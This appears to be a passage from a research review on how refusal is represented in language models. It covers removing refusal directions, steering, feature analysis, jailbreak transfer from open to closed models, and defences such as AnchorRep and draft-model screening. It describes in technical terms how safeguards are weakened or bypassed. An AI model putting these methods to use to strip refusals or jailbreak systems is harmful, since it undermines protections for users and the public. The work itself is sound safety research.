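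Young also switched off the written reasoning that some newer models produce before they answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026), steering a reasoning model away from refusal reversed 39% of its refusals when its original reasoning stayed in place, 70% when the reasoning was removed, and 94% when the model rewrote its reasoning under steering. Reasoning can thus support a refusal or undermine it, and Young's comparison does not measure either effect.

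### Possible reasons for resistance

Hadetskyi and colleagues say safety training is the strongest predictor of how much refusal a model loses. Their data can't separate the effect of training from that of many other factors, because most of the training methods in the study belong to a single developer. For example, they report that models trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, consistently lost only 5 to 8 points. All of these were Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and elsewhere the paper reports losses of 1 to 39 points in that family. The choice of GRPO probably doesn't explain the differences within the family.

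Agnihotri and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using versions of a single 1.7-billion-parameter model that differed only in the safety measures applied during pretraining. Versions trained on filtered text, or on text with unsafe material rewritten as cautionary lessons, lost many of their refusals after abliteration. The version that combined these measures with labels for harmful material and examples of refusals kept most of its refusals. They think this combination spreads information about safety across more of the model, leaving less of it on any one direction. They tested only 50 harmful requests per model, and it is unknown whether the result holds for a model hundreds of times larger.

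The wording of the refusals may also matter. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, starts from the observation that refusals in training data tend to open alike. If every example begins with "I'm sorry", each one pushes the model's activations in much the same direction during training, and removing that direction undoes much of the work. Labunets measures the variety of openings as

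variety = 1 / (share of the most common first word)

which is 1 if all refusals begin with the same word and 4 if four words are equally common. He trained a small OLMo model to refuse harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different first words, and compared the resulting models once each refused about 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the changes in activations spread over more dimensions, and removing one direction eliminated fewer refusals. Labunets doubts that variety alone would be a complete defence, and he did not test the removal of several directions. Young suggests this mechanism for the OLMo pair but did not measure it there.

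Architecture may also matter. Many of the largest open-weight models use a mixture of experts, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Hadetskyi and colleagues conjecture that such models resist more because they can distribute refusal among the experts, although the results for models with and without this design overlap substantially. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) found little sign that the design protects models. Steering against refusal got three mixture-of-experts models to answer between 65% and 95% of harmful requests, depending on the model and its system prompt. On average, a change based on a single expert achieved 78% of the full effect. The three models are far smaller than Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, so refusal could still be more dispersed in models of that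 size.

Some model architectures rescale each component's output before passing it on, which can restore part of a direction that an edit has removed. When Young accounted for this in one of his edits, refusals fell further in all four models he tried. But the difference between the two OLMo models narrowed only from 61 to 57 points, so the rescaling explains little of it.

Later layers might also compensate for what an edit removes, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported for models recalling facts. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the later layer was already counteracting the removed part before the edit, rather than responding to the damage. Suppose one component adds 10 points to a model's score for the answer "true", and a later component routinely subtracts 3 in response, leaving 7. Deleting the first component also ends the subtraction, so the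 score falls by 7 instead of 10, and the later component appears to have repaired 3 points of damage.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this by weakening the first component's signal in steps. If the later components were a backup, they should have stayed unchanged until the signal was nearly gone and then switched on. Instead, 68 of the 81 they examined changed in proportion to the signal, most in opposition to it. However, the models were judging whether simple statements were true, and nobody has shown that refusal works the same way. Young suggests that compensation may be why some newer models keep more of their refusals, but he did not measure it in any model he edited.

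## What steering and feature analysis show about refusal

Some models keep much of their refusal behavior after someone deletes a refusal direction, possibly because refusal involves more than one direction. Researchers have looked for others by steering models along many candidate directions and by breaking activations down into features. The number of directions that matter seems to depend on whether one is adding or removing refusal.

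### Steering compared with a permanent edit

Steering adds the same arrow to a model's activations every time the model runs:

new activations = old activations + *s* × *d*

Here *d* is the direction and *s* sets how strongly to push along it, with a negative *s* pushing against the behaviour. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so whoever runs the model can change *s* between requests or set it to zero. A permanent edit changes the model file itself and affects everyone who runs that file.

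Steering also differs from the deletion in the 2024 study because it adds the same vector to the activations for every text. In the toy model with the refusal direction (0, 1), deletion moves a harmful request from (3, 4) to (3, 0) and leaves a harmless one at (3, 0) unchanged. Steering with *s* = −4 also moves the harmful request to (3, 0), but it moves the harmless one to (3, −4), a point the model's activations may never have reached in training.

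People mostly steer models for purposes other than attacks. Researchers do it to find out what a direction does, and developers can do it to get a certain tone or output format without paying to retrain the model. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier attempts to use steering to make models more truthful, less sycophantic and better at reasoning.

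Steering can strengthen refusal too. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that two models refused unsafe requests most often when researchers steered them along a feature selected for its link to refusal. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that steering improved resistance to a jailbreak prompt, but that reversing the steering direction may make a model less safe.

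### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models can refuse requests for many reasons besides danger, such as lacking the ability to do the task or the information to answer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* covers 11 kinds of refusal. Six concern safety or content rules, and the rest include refusals of unfinished questions, requests that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

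The researchers, at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, computed a direction for each kind of refusal in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by subtracting averages, as the 2024 study had done. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two that are the same and 0 for two at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, directions for different kinds of refusal typically scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Directions from fresh samples of the same kind scored above 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain the lower scores.

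They then steered each model along each direction and gave it 200 requests, half of which it should have refused. They had picked the requests so that the unsteered model got exactly half of them right. Strong steering along any of the directions made Gemma refuse 92% to 100% of the requests it should have refused and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, so its accuracy stayed at about 50%. The researchers compare the directions to a single knob that turns up refusal for everything.

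Steering at nearly full strength can hide differences between directions, because any two look alike once the model refuses every request. The researchers also tried weaker steering and report the same pattern, with refusals of harmful and harmless requests rising together, although the directions from outside the safety group took effect more gradually. The direction for incomplete requests had little effect on Qwen, which refused about half of the harmful requests and about half of the harmless ones, as it had before steering.

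The wording of the refusals did change with the direction. When steered along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, Gemma cited its own nature or limits in every refusal. Along the direction for incomplete requests, it called the request unclear in 76% of its refusals. These results come from 25 requests per direction. The evidence is much weaker in Llama, where safety objections were the most common kind for nine of the 11 directions.

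Deleting the directions gave a less uniform result. On a pooled test of requests that the models had refused, deleting most single directions reversed few refusals, while deleting a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 70% to 87%, depending on the model. So the directions are nearly interchangeable for adding refusal but not for removing it. The paper says that deleting its general safety direction sharply reduced safety refusals, yet this reversed at most 14.1% of refusals in the pooled test. Both results can be true only if the pool contained few requests of the kind whose refusals fell sharply.

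### A shared core of features

Sparse autoencoders help to explain how directions can differ and still do much the same job. A model seems to use more concepts than it has numbers in its activations, so the concepts have to share numbers. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them again by rewriting the activations *x* as a sum:

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is the fixed direction of one feature, and each *z* is the strength of that feature in the current text. There are many more features than activations, but only a few *z* values can be nonzero at a time. One half of the network computes the *z* values, the other half rebuilds the activations from them, and training reduces the difference between the rebuilt and original activations. Analysts name each feature after training, by reading the texts in which it is active, rather than choosing the concepts in advance.

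Suppose each activation consists of two numbers and there are three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The point (3, 4) could be 3 of the first feature plus 4 of the second, or 5 of the third. A sparse autoencoder favours the description with one feature. This assumes that the model itself works with few concepts at a time, which may not be true.

The Qatar group used ready-made sparse autoencoders for Gemma and Llama, but could not find a public one for their version of Qwen. They looked for features active more often in harmful requests the model refused than in harmless requests it answered. A few of these features recurred across the 11 kinds of refusal. A larger number appeared in only one or a few kinds, such as features linked to brief statements of confusion or to legal disclaimers. Steering along a handful of refusal features increased refusals of both harmful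 and harmless requests, as before, while steering along random features had a much weaker effect. They could also rebuild the original directions from refusal features, with similarities of about 0.85 to 0.97.

A small example shows how a shared core could produce these results. Suppose three numbers describe a model's internal state. The first is the core, and the other two each belong to a different kind of refusal. The two refusal directions are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and their cosine similarity is ½, in the middle of the range the researchers measured. Adding either direction raises the core by 1, so the model refuses in both cases, but in different words. Deleting the first direction from a request of the second kind, at (1, 0, 1), leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1). This still has half of the core, which may be enough for a refusal.

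When Hadetskyi and colleagues tried to remove only refusals about cybersecurity from the larger models, refusals about misinformation fell as well. A shared core would also explain this result.

The meaning of the core features is less certain. A language model helped label them, and several got a label about harm when the examples came from one dataset but about the model's limits when they came from another. The researchers also read the activations at only one position, just before the reply, where a feature might reflect the decision to refuse rather than the reason for it. They make no claim about models with 70 billion parameters or more.

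### Cones and independent directions

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* used a program, rather than averages, to search for directions that caused refusals when added, prevented them when deleted, and left answers to harmless requests unchanged. In every model the researchers tested, the program found whole regions of these directions, with up to five dimensions, which they call concept cones. A two-dimensional cone is the wedge between two arrows that start at the same point, and every direction in that wedge controls refusal. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models appeared to support cones with more dimensions.

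The directions in a cone could still be different ways of manipulating one mechanism. Choosing directions at right angles to each other does not rule this out, because later layers can mix them. When the researchers deleted one direction, a second direction at right angles to it became weaker in later layers. They therefore set a stricter test, in which deleting either direction must leave the strength of the other unchanged in every layer. Several directions came close to passing while still controlling refusal, though each new one tended to be less effective than the last. In a small Gemma model, deleting more of them together removed more refusals, which is good evidence that they act through partly separate mechanisms.

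An optimisation program may also find directions that disturb refusal but that the model never uses for real text. The researchers partly addressed this by finding strings of text that weakened one of the independent directions, so inputs can at least affect it. A problem that is harder to resolve is that every search used the same sample answers and refusals, which the researchers had made with the old average-difference direction. They acknowledge that this reuse may have kept the program from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

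Some of the dispute is about what "single" means. The later work does not contradict the 2024 removal results, but the cones rule out the stronger reading that no other direction controls refusal. The deletion results for the 11 kinds also suggest that removing a direction computed from one kind of request can leave other refusals in place.

### How a model can register harm and still comply

All of these studies count refusals, but a refusal may depend on whether the model has first classified the request as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that models encode the two at different token positions. At the end of the user's request, the activations for harmful requests grouped together, whether or not the model went on to refuse. Just before the reply, the activations for harmful requests that the model was about to answer grouped with those for other accepted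 requests.

Models steered along the refusal direction generally still answered "No" when asked whether a harmless request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction instead changed the answer to "Certainly". This change is strong evidence because a push towards refusal alone would be unlikely to produce it. The "No" answers are weaker evidence, since a push towards refusal makes that word more likely anyway.

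In an exchange with a reader about their paper, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers called the refusal direction shallow because it directly elicits refusal words. A steered model might therefore answer "No" regardless of what it had encoded about the request.

They also found that refusal directions were more consistent across categories of risk than harmfulness directions were. This is in slight tension with the Qatar group's 11 distinct refusal directions, but the risk categories all concerned harm, and the Qatar group also found that safety-related directions were closer to one another than to the rest.

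If a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, a further step must link the two, and that step can fail. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) describes this step as a threshold. Some requests produce activations that clearly indicate harmful content but have too small a component along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal.

The form of a question can have a similar effect. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two models a public test of hazardous knowledge in both multiple-choice and open-question form. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they usually refused in open form as on questions they never refused. In Llama-3.1-8B, activations aligned with the refusal direction only about a third as closely in the multiple-choice version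 as in the open version. Disabling some of the components that select an answer raised the probability of refusal only from under 1% to about 5%, so competition from those components is probably not the whole explanation. The result also supports Dombrowski and colleagues' decision to measure willingness separately, since multiple-choice scores are a poor measure of it.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked the refusal and harmfulness signals into the model's reply. Of three jailbreaks, one lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal high, another did the reverse, and the third lowered both. Once the model was writing a harmful answer, the harmfulness signal came back, strongly for two of the jailbreaks and moderately for the third. By then the reply was under way, and Qi and colleagues found that refusal training mostly affects the first few words.

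Chua and colleagues computed this harmfulness direction by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, so harmful text will tend to score high on it whether or not the rest of the model uses the score as a signal of harm. Their measurement therefore supports a weaker claim than their statement that the model knows what it is producing.

The separation between a model's harmfulness and refusal signals is useful for defence. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal harmfulness signal. The researchers built a detector on that signal, which was right 75% of the time for persuasive jailbreaks against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate filter model. Chua and colleagues instead trained models so that the two signals rise together, which cut the average attack success rate more than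 fourfold in both of their main models. They designed this training for attackers who can only send prompts. An attacker with the weights can leave the detector off or try to undo the training.

### Steering that weakens safeguards by accident

A developer who steers a model for a harmless purpose may weaken its refusals without meaning to. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested this on several families of open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They gave the models 100 harmful requests while steering them along random directions, and also tested one Llama model while steering it along features from a sparse autoencoder. A judge model classified the replies as safe or unsafe, counting incoherent ones as safe.

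In the first version of *The Rogue Scalpel*, steering in random directions raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to between 2% and 27%, and steering with features raised it by a further 2 to 4 points. The version for the 2026 ICLR conference gives a range of 1% to 13% for random directions and describes the effect of features as "comparable". The revision keeps the main finding but drops the claim that meaningful features are worse than random directions. Features that overcame refusal on one request often failed on others, so a developer could not simply keep a list of dangerous features.

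Chance overlap with the refusal direction is unlikely to explain the random directions' effect. In a space with *n* dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically only about 1/√*n*. With 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or less than 0.02, and half of the random directions would push towards refusal. Large pushes probably disturb refusal in other ways as well.

Overlap with refusal seems to matter much more for directions that represent behaviours. Li and colleagues steered six models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, along directions for traits such as openness, none chosen for a connection with refusal. On plain harmful requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreak templates added, steering raised the rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the trait. In five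 of the six models, a direction's overlap with refusal accounted for at least 85% of the variation in its effect under one of the templates, but in the smallest model it accounted for almost none.

This overlap appears to be only part of the explanation, because removing it from the steering directions reduced their effect by only 15% to 25% on average in those five models. The overlap may accompany other differences that also affect refusal. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal has further dimensions, or that later layers rebuild the removed part. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* is more optimistic. Its method searches for the part of a steering direction that damages safety and removes it, keeping most of the intended effect while limiting false refusals.

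Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested steering that a developer might use to improve an ordinary product. They steered three open-weight models to refuse fewer harmless requests or to write in JSON, a standard data format, and computed both steering directions from harmless examples. Gemma 7B's refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and its share of valid JSON output rose from 69% to 81%. But the models also answered more harmful requests, and when the researchers added automated jailbreaks, the attack success rate reached nearly 99% in some cases.

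This is expected for the steering against refusal, because the researchers computed the direction by contrasting refusals with compliant replies and then reversed it. The formatting result is more surprising. They think both kinds of steering make the first words of a reply less likely to be a refusal, which would be enough to produce the effect if refusal training is as shallow as Qi and colleagues believe. The attackers in these tests could only send prompts, so a developer who steers a closed model could make it vulnerable in the same way.

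Steering also disturbs behavior other than refusal. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) calls feature steering "rarely clean" and tries to predict which features will cause the fewest side effects when steered. *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark, found that steering to reduce false statements also shifted models' political leaning, up to 21% to the right in one model and 19% to the left in another.

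A drop in refusals may not mean that a steered model is giving useful answers to harmful requests. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, steering along a random feature brought refusals close to zero for both safe and unsafe requests, a far larger effect than in *The Rogue Scalpel*. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the steering disrupted the model's behavior in general.

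### Whether attackers have gained from the finer analysis

Newer methods have been little better at removing refusal than subtracting averages. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, deleting a direction found by optimisation worked about as well as deleting the average-difference direction, although the optimised direction did better on average when the researchers subtracted a fixed amount of it instead. *SteeringSafety* describes the average-difference method as consistently effective. Sparse autoencoders look even less useful to an attacker. They require a second network trained for the particular model, and in the Qatar study their refusal features mostly rebuilt directions the researchers had already found by subtraction.

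The clearest practical gain from the optimised direction is that deleting it has smaller side effects. Arditi and colleagues found that deleting their average-difference direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA, and pointed out that the test's subjects are close to those that models learn to refuse. With the optimised direction, the loss was 40% smaller on average. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 unmodified, 52.8 with the average-difference direction deleted and 56.7 with the optimised one deleted. So at least part of the original loss came from an imprecise direction rather than from losing refusal itself, and an attacker who wants an accurate model would benefit from using the more precise one.

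The finer analysis has been more useful for understanding refusal than for attacking it. It helps explain why an edit aimed at one subject affects others, why a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, and why a formatting change can weaken a safeguard. It could become more useful to attackers if larger models spread refusal over more independent directions. The Qwen 2.5 results are tentative evidence that they do, but the largest model in that comparison had 14 billion parameters, and the largest in the study of 11 refusal types had 9 billion.

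## Why some jailbreaks work on several models

Changing a model's activations requires a copy of the model, but a jailbreak prompt is just text that anyone can send to a different model. Sometimes the prompt works there too, which researchers call transfer. An attacker can therefore develop a prompt on an open-weight model, with full access to its internals, and then try it on a closed one. Several groups have done this with commercial services. But transfer is unpredictable, and many prompts that work well on one model fail on another.

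*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) looks for a way to predict whether a jailbreak that works on one model will work on another. The researchers suspected that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how a model represents text, in which case models with similar representations should share those flaws.

### Which prompts each model places together

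Two models' activations are hard to compare directly because they are lists of numbers that may differ in length, and the fourth number in one model need not mean the same as the fourth in the other. Angell and colleagues instead compared which texts lie close together within each model. They took a set of harmless prompts and recorded each one's nearest neighbours in one model's activations and then in the other's.

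Suppose there are four prompts, asking for a pancake recipe, a bread recipe, a poem about rain and a poem about the harvest, and each has one nearest neighbour. In the first model, the two recipes are nearest to each other, and so are the two poems. The second model differs only in placing the harvest poem nearest to the bread recipe. Each model then has four pairings of a prompt with its neighbour. Three pairings occur in both models, and there are five different ones in total:

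similarity = pairings in both models / pairings in either model = 3/5 = 0.6

The real comparison used 10,000 harmless instructions with 100 neighbours each. Two models with random neighbours would score about 0.005, and actual pairs of models rarely scored above 0.5. The researchers chose harmless prompts so that the score would not simply reflect the models' refusal training.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that making models deeper or wider can inflate their similarity scores. After a correction for this, similarity in which inputs are neighbours largely remained, but similarity in overall structure mostly disappeared. Comparing neighbours, as Angell and colleagues did, was therefore a fairly good choice, but their scores lack the correction and their models ranged from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, so model size may have inflated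 the scores. Two models can also have the same neighbours at different distances, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) warns against reading a rise in one score as convergence in every respect.

### The test on 20 models

Angell and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 inputs, and collected ten answers to each input from every model, about two million in total. The StrongREJECT judge scored each answer from 0 to 1. A jailbreak's strength on a model was its average score over the ten answers, and the jailbreak counted as successful if the best answer scored at least 0.5. For nearly one input in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1, so a single answer would often have been misleading.

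For each pair of models, the researchers then measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Their statistic is the probability that a randomly chosen input that succeeded on the second model was stronger on the first than a randomly chosen input that failed on the second. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect prediction. The researchers averaged the two directions for each pair, which reduced 380 results to 190.

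A prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another better when the two models were more similar. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs transferred well. This is probably because some strategies work better than others on almost any model, so a prompt's strength on one model helps predict its success on others. The statistic could be close to 1 even if only a handful of prompts worked on the target, as long as those were the strongest ones on the source, because it measures how well strength predicts success and not how often prompts succeed.

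The pattern was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which the researchers take as a sign that it strengthens with scale. Only six of their models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter Llama releases, so the evidence is weak. The researchers also measured similarity only at the layer where it best predicted transfer. Choosing the layer using the same data that tests the prediction tends to make the prediction look better than it is.

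### Whether similarity causes transfer

Models in one family often share training data, developers and safety methods, any of which could give them similar representations and make them vulnerable to the same prompts. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained small image and text models while controlling how much their data and tasks overlapped. Models that shared more data or more tasks had more similar representations. Shared data might also directly give two models the same weaknesses, in which case their similar representations would not be the cause.

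Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. The two models became more similar, and jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator succeeded more often on the model it imitated. The imitated model had not changed, so a change in its safeguards cannot explain the increase. The imitator also had no examples of the other model's refusals to copy, because it had not seen that model's answers to harmful requests. This is much stronger evidence that similarity helps jailbreaks transfer than a correlation among finished models is.

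The experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of the representations. An imitator also behaves more like the model it imitates, and this shared behaviour may explain why jailbreaks transfer. The set of "strong" jailbreaks also changed during training, because the researchers measured strength on the imitator each time. If the imitator became harder to fool, the prompts that remained strong could be ones that work on most models. Similarity rose early and then levelled off, while transfer followed a somewhat different pattern, which the researchers attribute to measuring similarity at only one layer. They trained three pairs of models, once each.

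The researchers later retitled the paper *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. The original title used "predict" instead of "emerges from", and "predict" is closer to what the experiments support.

### Changing the text and changing the activations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that text attacks transfer because models trained on similar data respond to text in similar ways, even if their activations differ. The argument starts with two networks that produce identical outputs when given the same input but store the information differently.

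In the toy model, a harmful request has the activations (3, 4), and the second number is the refusal signal. A second model stores the same two numbers in the opposite order, so the request is (4, 3) and the refusal signal is the first number. Any rewording that lowers the signal in one model lowers it equally in the other. If an attacker instead subtracts (0, 4) from the activations, the first model moves to (3, 0) and its refusal signal disappears, but the second moves to (4, −1) and its refusal signal is still 4.

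A direct change to one model's activations is very unlikely to work on another model by chance, because activations have thousands of dimensions. If the second model's activations are a random rotation of the first's, the change moves them in a random direction. That direction barely overlaps with the second model's refusal direction, and the change is as likely to strengthen refusal as to weaken it.

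Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in trained networks. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Altered images that fooled one classifier usually fooled the others, but changes to one classifier's internal activations mostly did not work on the others. For language models, they left the written prompt unchanged and inserted numbers fitted to one model before it. These attacks had almost no effect on independently developed models, but they often worked across 13 versions of a single Llama model that had received different amounts and kinds of further training. The 13 versions had nearly parallel activations for the same text, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independent models. The attacks were unstable even on the models they were made for, which the researchers say limits their conclusions about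 language models.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Swapping the two numbers in the toy model changes no distances, so every prompt keeps the same neighbours, and Angell and colleagues' measure would give the two models a perfect score of 1. Two models can therefore have "similar representations" by this measure even if their activations look nothing alike when compared number by number. Gupta and colleagues' result concerns this stricter, number-by-number alignment. It suggests that a refusal direction computed in one model would be of little use if someone subtracted it from an unrelated one, though they did not test refusal directions.

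Work on image classifiers may link the two explanations. According to *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), earlier researchers found that different classifiers tend to learn the same fragile features, which are patterns that help with ordinary images but are easy to disturb. Models that rely on the same fragile features would represent inputs similarly and fail in similar ways.

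### Gaps in safety training

A more familiar explanation of jailbreaks is that safety training has gaps. Developers train a model to refuse plainly worded requests in common languages, but the model can also read rare languages and simple codes, which its refusal examples may not cover. On this view, a developer can close a gap by adding the missing examples.

Angell and colleagues think this is only part of the explanation, and that jailbreaks also exploit "a more fundamental flaw" in how models represent text. Their best evidence is the imitation experiment, in which a model became a better guide to another model's jailbreaks by imitating its harmless answers. If a jailbreak worked only because one developer accidentally left something out of its refusal examples, there would be no obvious reason for this imitation to help.

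But the two explanations may describe the same thing. Whether a model that learned to refuse an English request also refuses a coded version depends partly on how similarly it represents the two requests. Models with similar representations would then generalize from refusal training in similar ways and end up with the same gaps. More refusal examples might still close those gaps. Researchers could separate the explanations by giving similar models very different refusal training and checking whether jailbreaks still transfer, which Angell and colleagues did not do.

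What developers should do depends on which explanation is correct. Angell and colleagues argue that stronger refusal training cannot fix the problem, because attackers can always prepare prompts on an imitator. They recommend external safeguards, which developers can test and update separately from the model. Two papers from 2026 base defences on transfer itself, one by retraining the model and the other by screening its prompts.

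### Moving a model away from those attackers can study

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to represent harmful prompts differently from a second, unchanged model called the anchor. This is meant to stop the defended model from sharing the structure that attackers can study in other open-weight models. The training also pushes the model to refuse harmful prompts and to keep its replies to harmless prompts much as they were. It uses 30 harmful prompts and no jailbreaks.

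Wertheizer and colleagues attacked five defended models with 2,000 prompts whose suffixes they prepared on 20 open-weight models. Defending Mistral-7B cut the attack success rate from 36% to 1.1% and raised its refusal rate on a set of harmless but sensitive prompts by 4.1 percentage points. The other four models also finished at 1.1% or below, but all of them started below 3%, so the evidence for a large benefit comes only from Mistral-7B.

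It is also unclear whether moving away from the anchor is what stops the attacks. When the researchers removed that goal from the Mistral training and kept the rest, none of the transferred attacks succeeded, but false refusals rose by 32.4 points instead of 4.1. In this comparison, the other goals were enough to block the attacks, and the anchor goal helped keep the model usable. However, the researchers report that in earlier trials the anchor goal alone stopped nearly all attacks, though at that strength it also damaged replies to harmless prompts.

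The paper bases its case for shared structure on a correlation between how similar two models are and how well attacks transfer between them. Within families of related models, the rank correlation was +0.91, where +1 means the two orderings match exactly. That figure excludes one model whose attacks worked on its relatives far better than theirs worked on it, and including it lowers the correlation to +0.78. Across families, the correlation was −0.34, so attacks tended to transfer somewhat less between more similar models.

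Differences in how well the targets resist attack could explain much of this correlation. Of the 26 within-family pairs, 15 come from the Mistral family, where similarity was close to its maximum. Averaged over both directions, attacks succeeded at least 29% of the time in each of these pairs, compared with at most 19% in the other 11. If the Mistral pairs also had the 15 highest similarity scores, as the reported ranges suggest, the correlation would be about +0.73 even if similarity and attack success were unrelated within each family.

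Many Mistral-family models were also vulnerable to attacks prepared on models outside the family. Attacks prepared on Mistral-7B succeeded 47% of the time on average against the six other models in its family. Attacks prepared on Llama-2, which represents harmful prompts very differently, had the same average success rate against those six models. A model that is vulnerable to attacks in general can therefore easily be mistaken for one that is similar to the model the attacks were prepared on. This doesn't refute Angell and colleagues, who used a different measure and many kinds of jailbreak.

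The defended models sometimes answered harmful requests without giving any usable information, which Wertheizer and colleagues call "hollow compliance". One such reply described a fictional mind-reading device. The researchers checked by hand every reply that their automated judge had flagged as a successful attack. A phrase list would have counted hollow replies as successes, as it did with the empty answers that Souly and colleagues studied.

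AnchorRep is designed to defend against attackers who prepare prompts on other models. The researchers also tested it against five attacks prepared on the defended models themselves. It lowered the success rate in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model and raised it in none. On the two largest models, an attack that alters the numbers representing the prompt still succeeded between 40% and 88% of the time. None of the five attacks changed the models' weights, although anyone who downloads a defended model can change them.

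### Small models that answer first

The other defence, from Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, leaves the main model unchanged. It first sends each prompt to a very small model and collects several draft answers. A guard model reads the prompt together with the drafts, and if too many are unsafe, the large model never receives the prompt. The quality of the drafts hardly matters because the user does not see them.

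This works because a jailbreak can be detected even if it transfers only some of the time. Harmless prompts almost never produced unsafe drafts, whereas jailbreaks often produced a few. If each draft independently has a 10% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe draft in 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The tested system required more than one unsafe draft before it blocked a prompt, so it would catch fewer than 88% of such jailbreaks.

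The system let through 32.4% fewer jailbreaks on average than the same guard reading only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for one type of attack, which searches for suffixes, but less than 8% for another, which evolves readable prompts. The system passed 98% of harmless prompts, about the same as the guard alone.

More surprisingly, the draft system missed 17.4% fewer attacks on average than a guard that reads the large model's actual answer, although the results varied so much that it probably did worse in some cases. Cai and colleagues suggest that several drafts carry more information than one finished answer. Screening with drafts also took only 0.4 to 1.4 seconds per blocked prompt, while one of the large models took more than five minutes to produce a full answer.

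The unsafe drafts may not all be evidence of transfer. The two draft models in the main test have only 125 and 135 million parameters. Models that small may have few safeguards for a jailbreak to overcome, so they might produce unsafe text simply because the prompt asks for it. They would still be useful detectors, but for a different reason from the one Angell and colleagues propose.

An attacker who knows about the screening could look for prompts that fool the large model but not the small one. Cai and colleagues think this would be difficult because the two models split text into different pieces. They base this on the system's performance against ordinary jailbreaks, which is weaker evidence than a test against attackers trying to evade the screening.

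## Whether attacks prepared on open models reach closed ones

In nearly all of the transfer experiments described so far, researchers prepared attacks on one open-weight model and tried them on another. Closed models are harder to test because outsiders see only what a service returns, and the service may include filters as well as a model. Discussions of closed models also tend to merge three questions that have different answers so far. No one can make the edit that removes refusal in a closed model. Prompts prepared on open models sometimes work on closed ones. It is not clear that reading an open model's activations produces prompts that transfer better than those prepared from text alone.

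### The edit needs the weights

A customer who sends text to a service cannot change the model's weights or activations, and so cannot remove a refusal direction. Computing the direction on an open model first doesn't help, because the customer has no way to apply it to the closed one. Judging by Gupta and colleagues' evidence, the direction would probably not fit an unrelated model anyway. Even a fine-tuning service accepts only training examples, not direct edits to the weights or activations.

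A closed product built on a published model is a partial exception. Its customers still cannot edit it, but anyone can download the published model and prepare prompts on that. Such prompts would probably transfer better than most, because versions of one model tend to have similar activations.

### Prompts tried on commercial models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that nonsensical suffixes found using open models also got commercial chatbots to answer harmful requests. But in 2024, Meade and colleagues found that such suffixes often failed on other models, and Schaeffer and colleagues had little success transferring image jailbreaks. In 2025, Angell and colleagues still described transfer as "highly inconsistent, unpredictable", especially against models with extensive preference or safety training.

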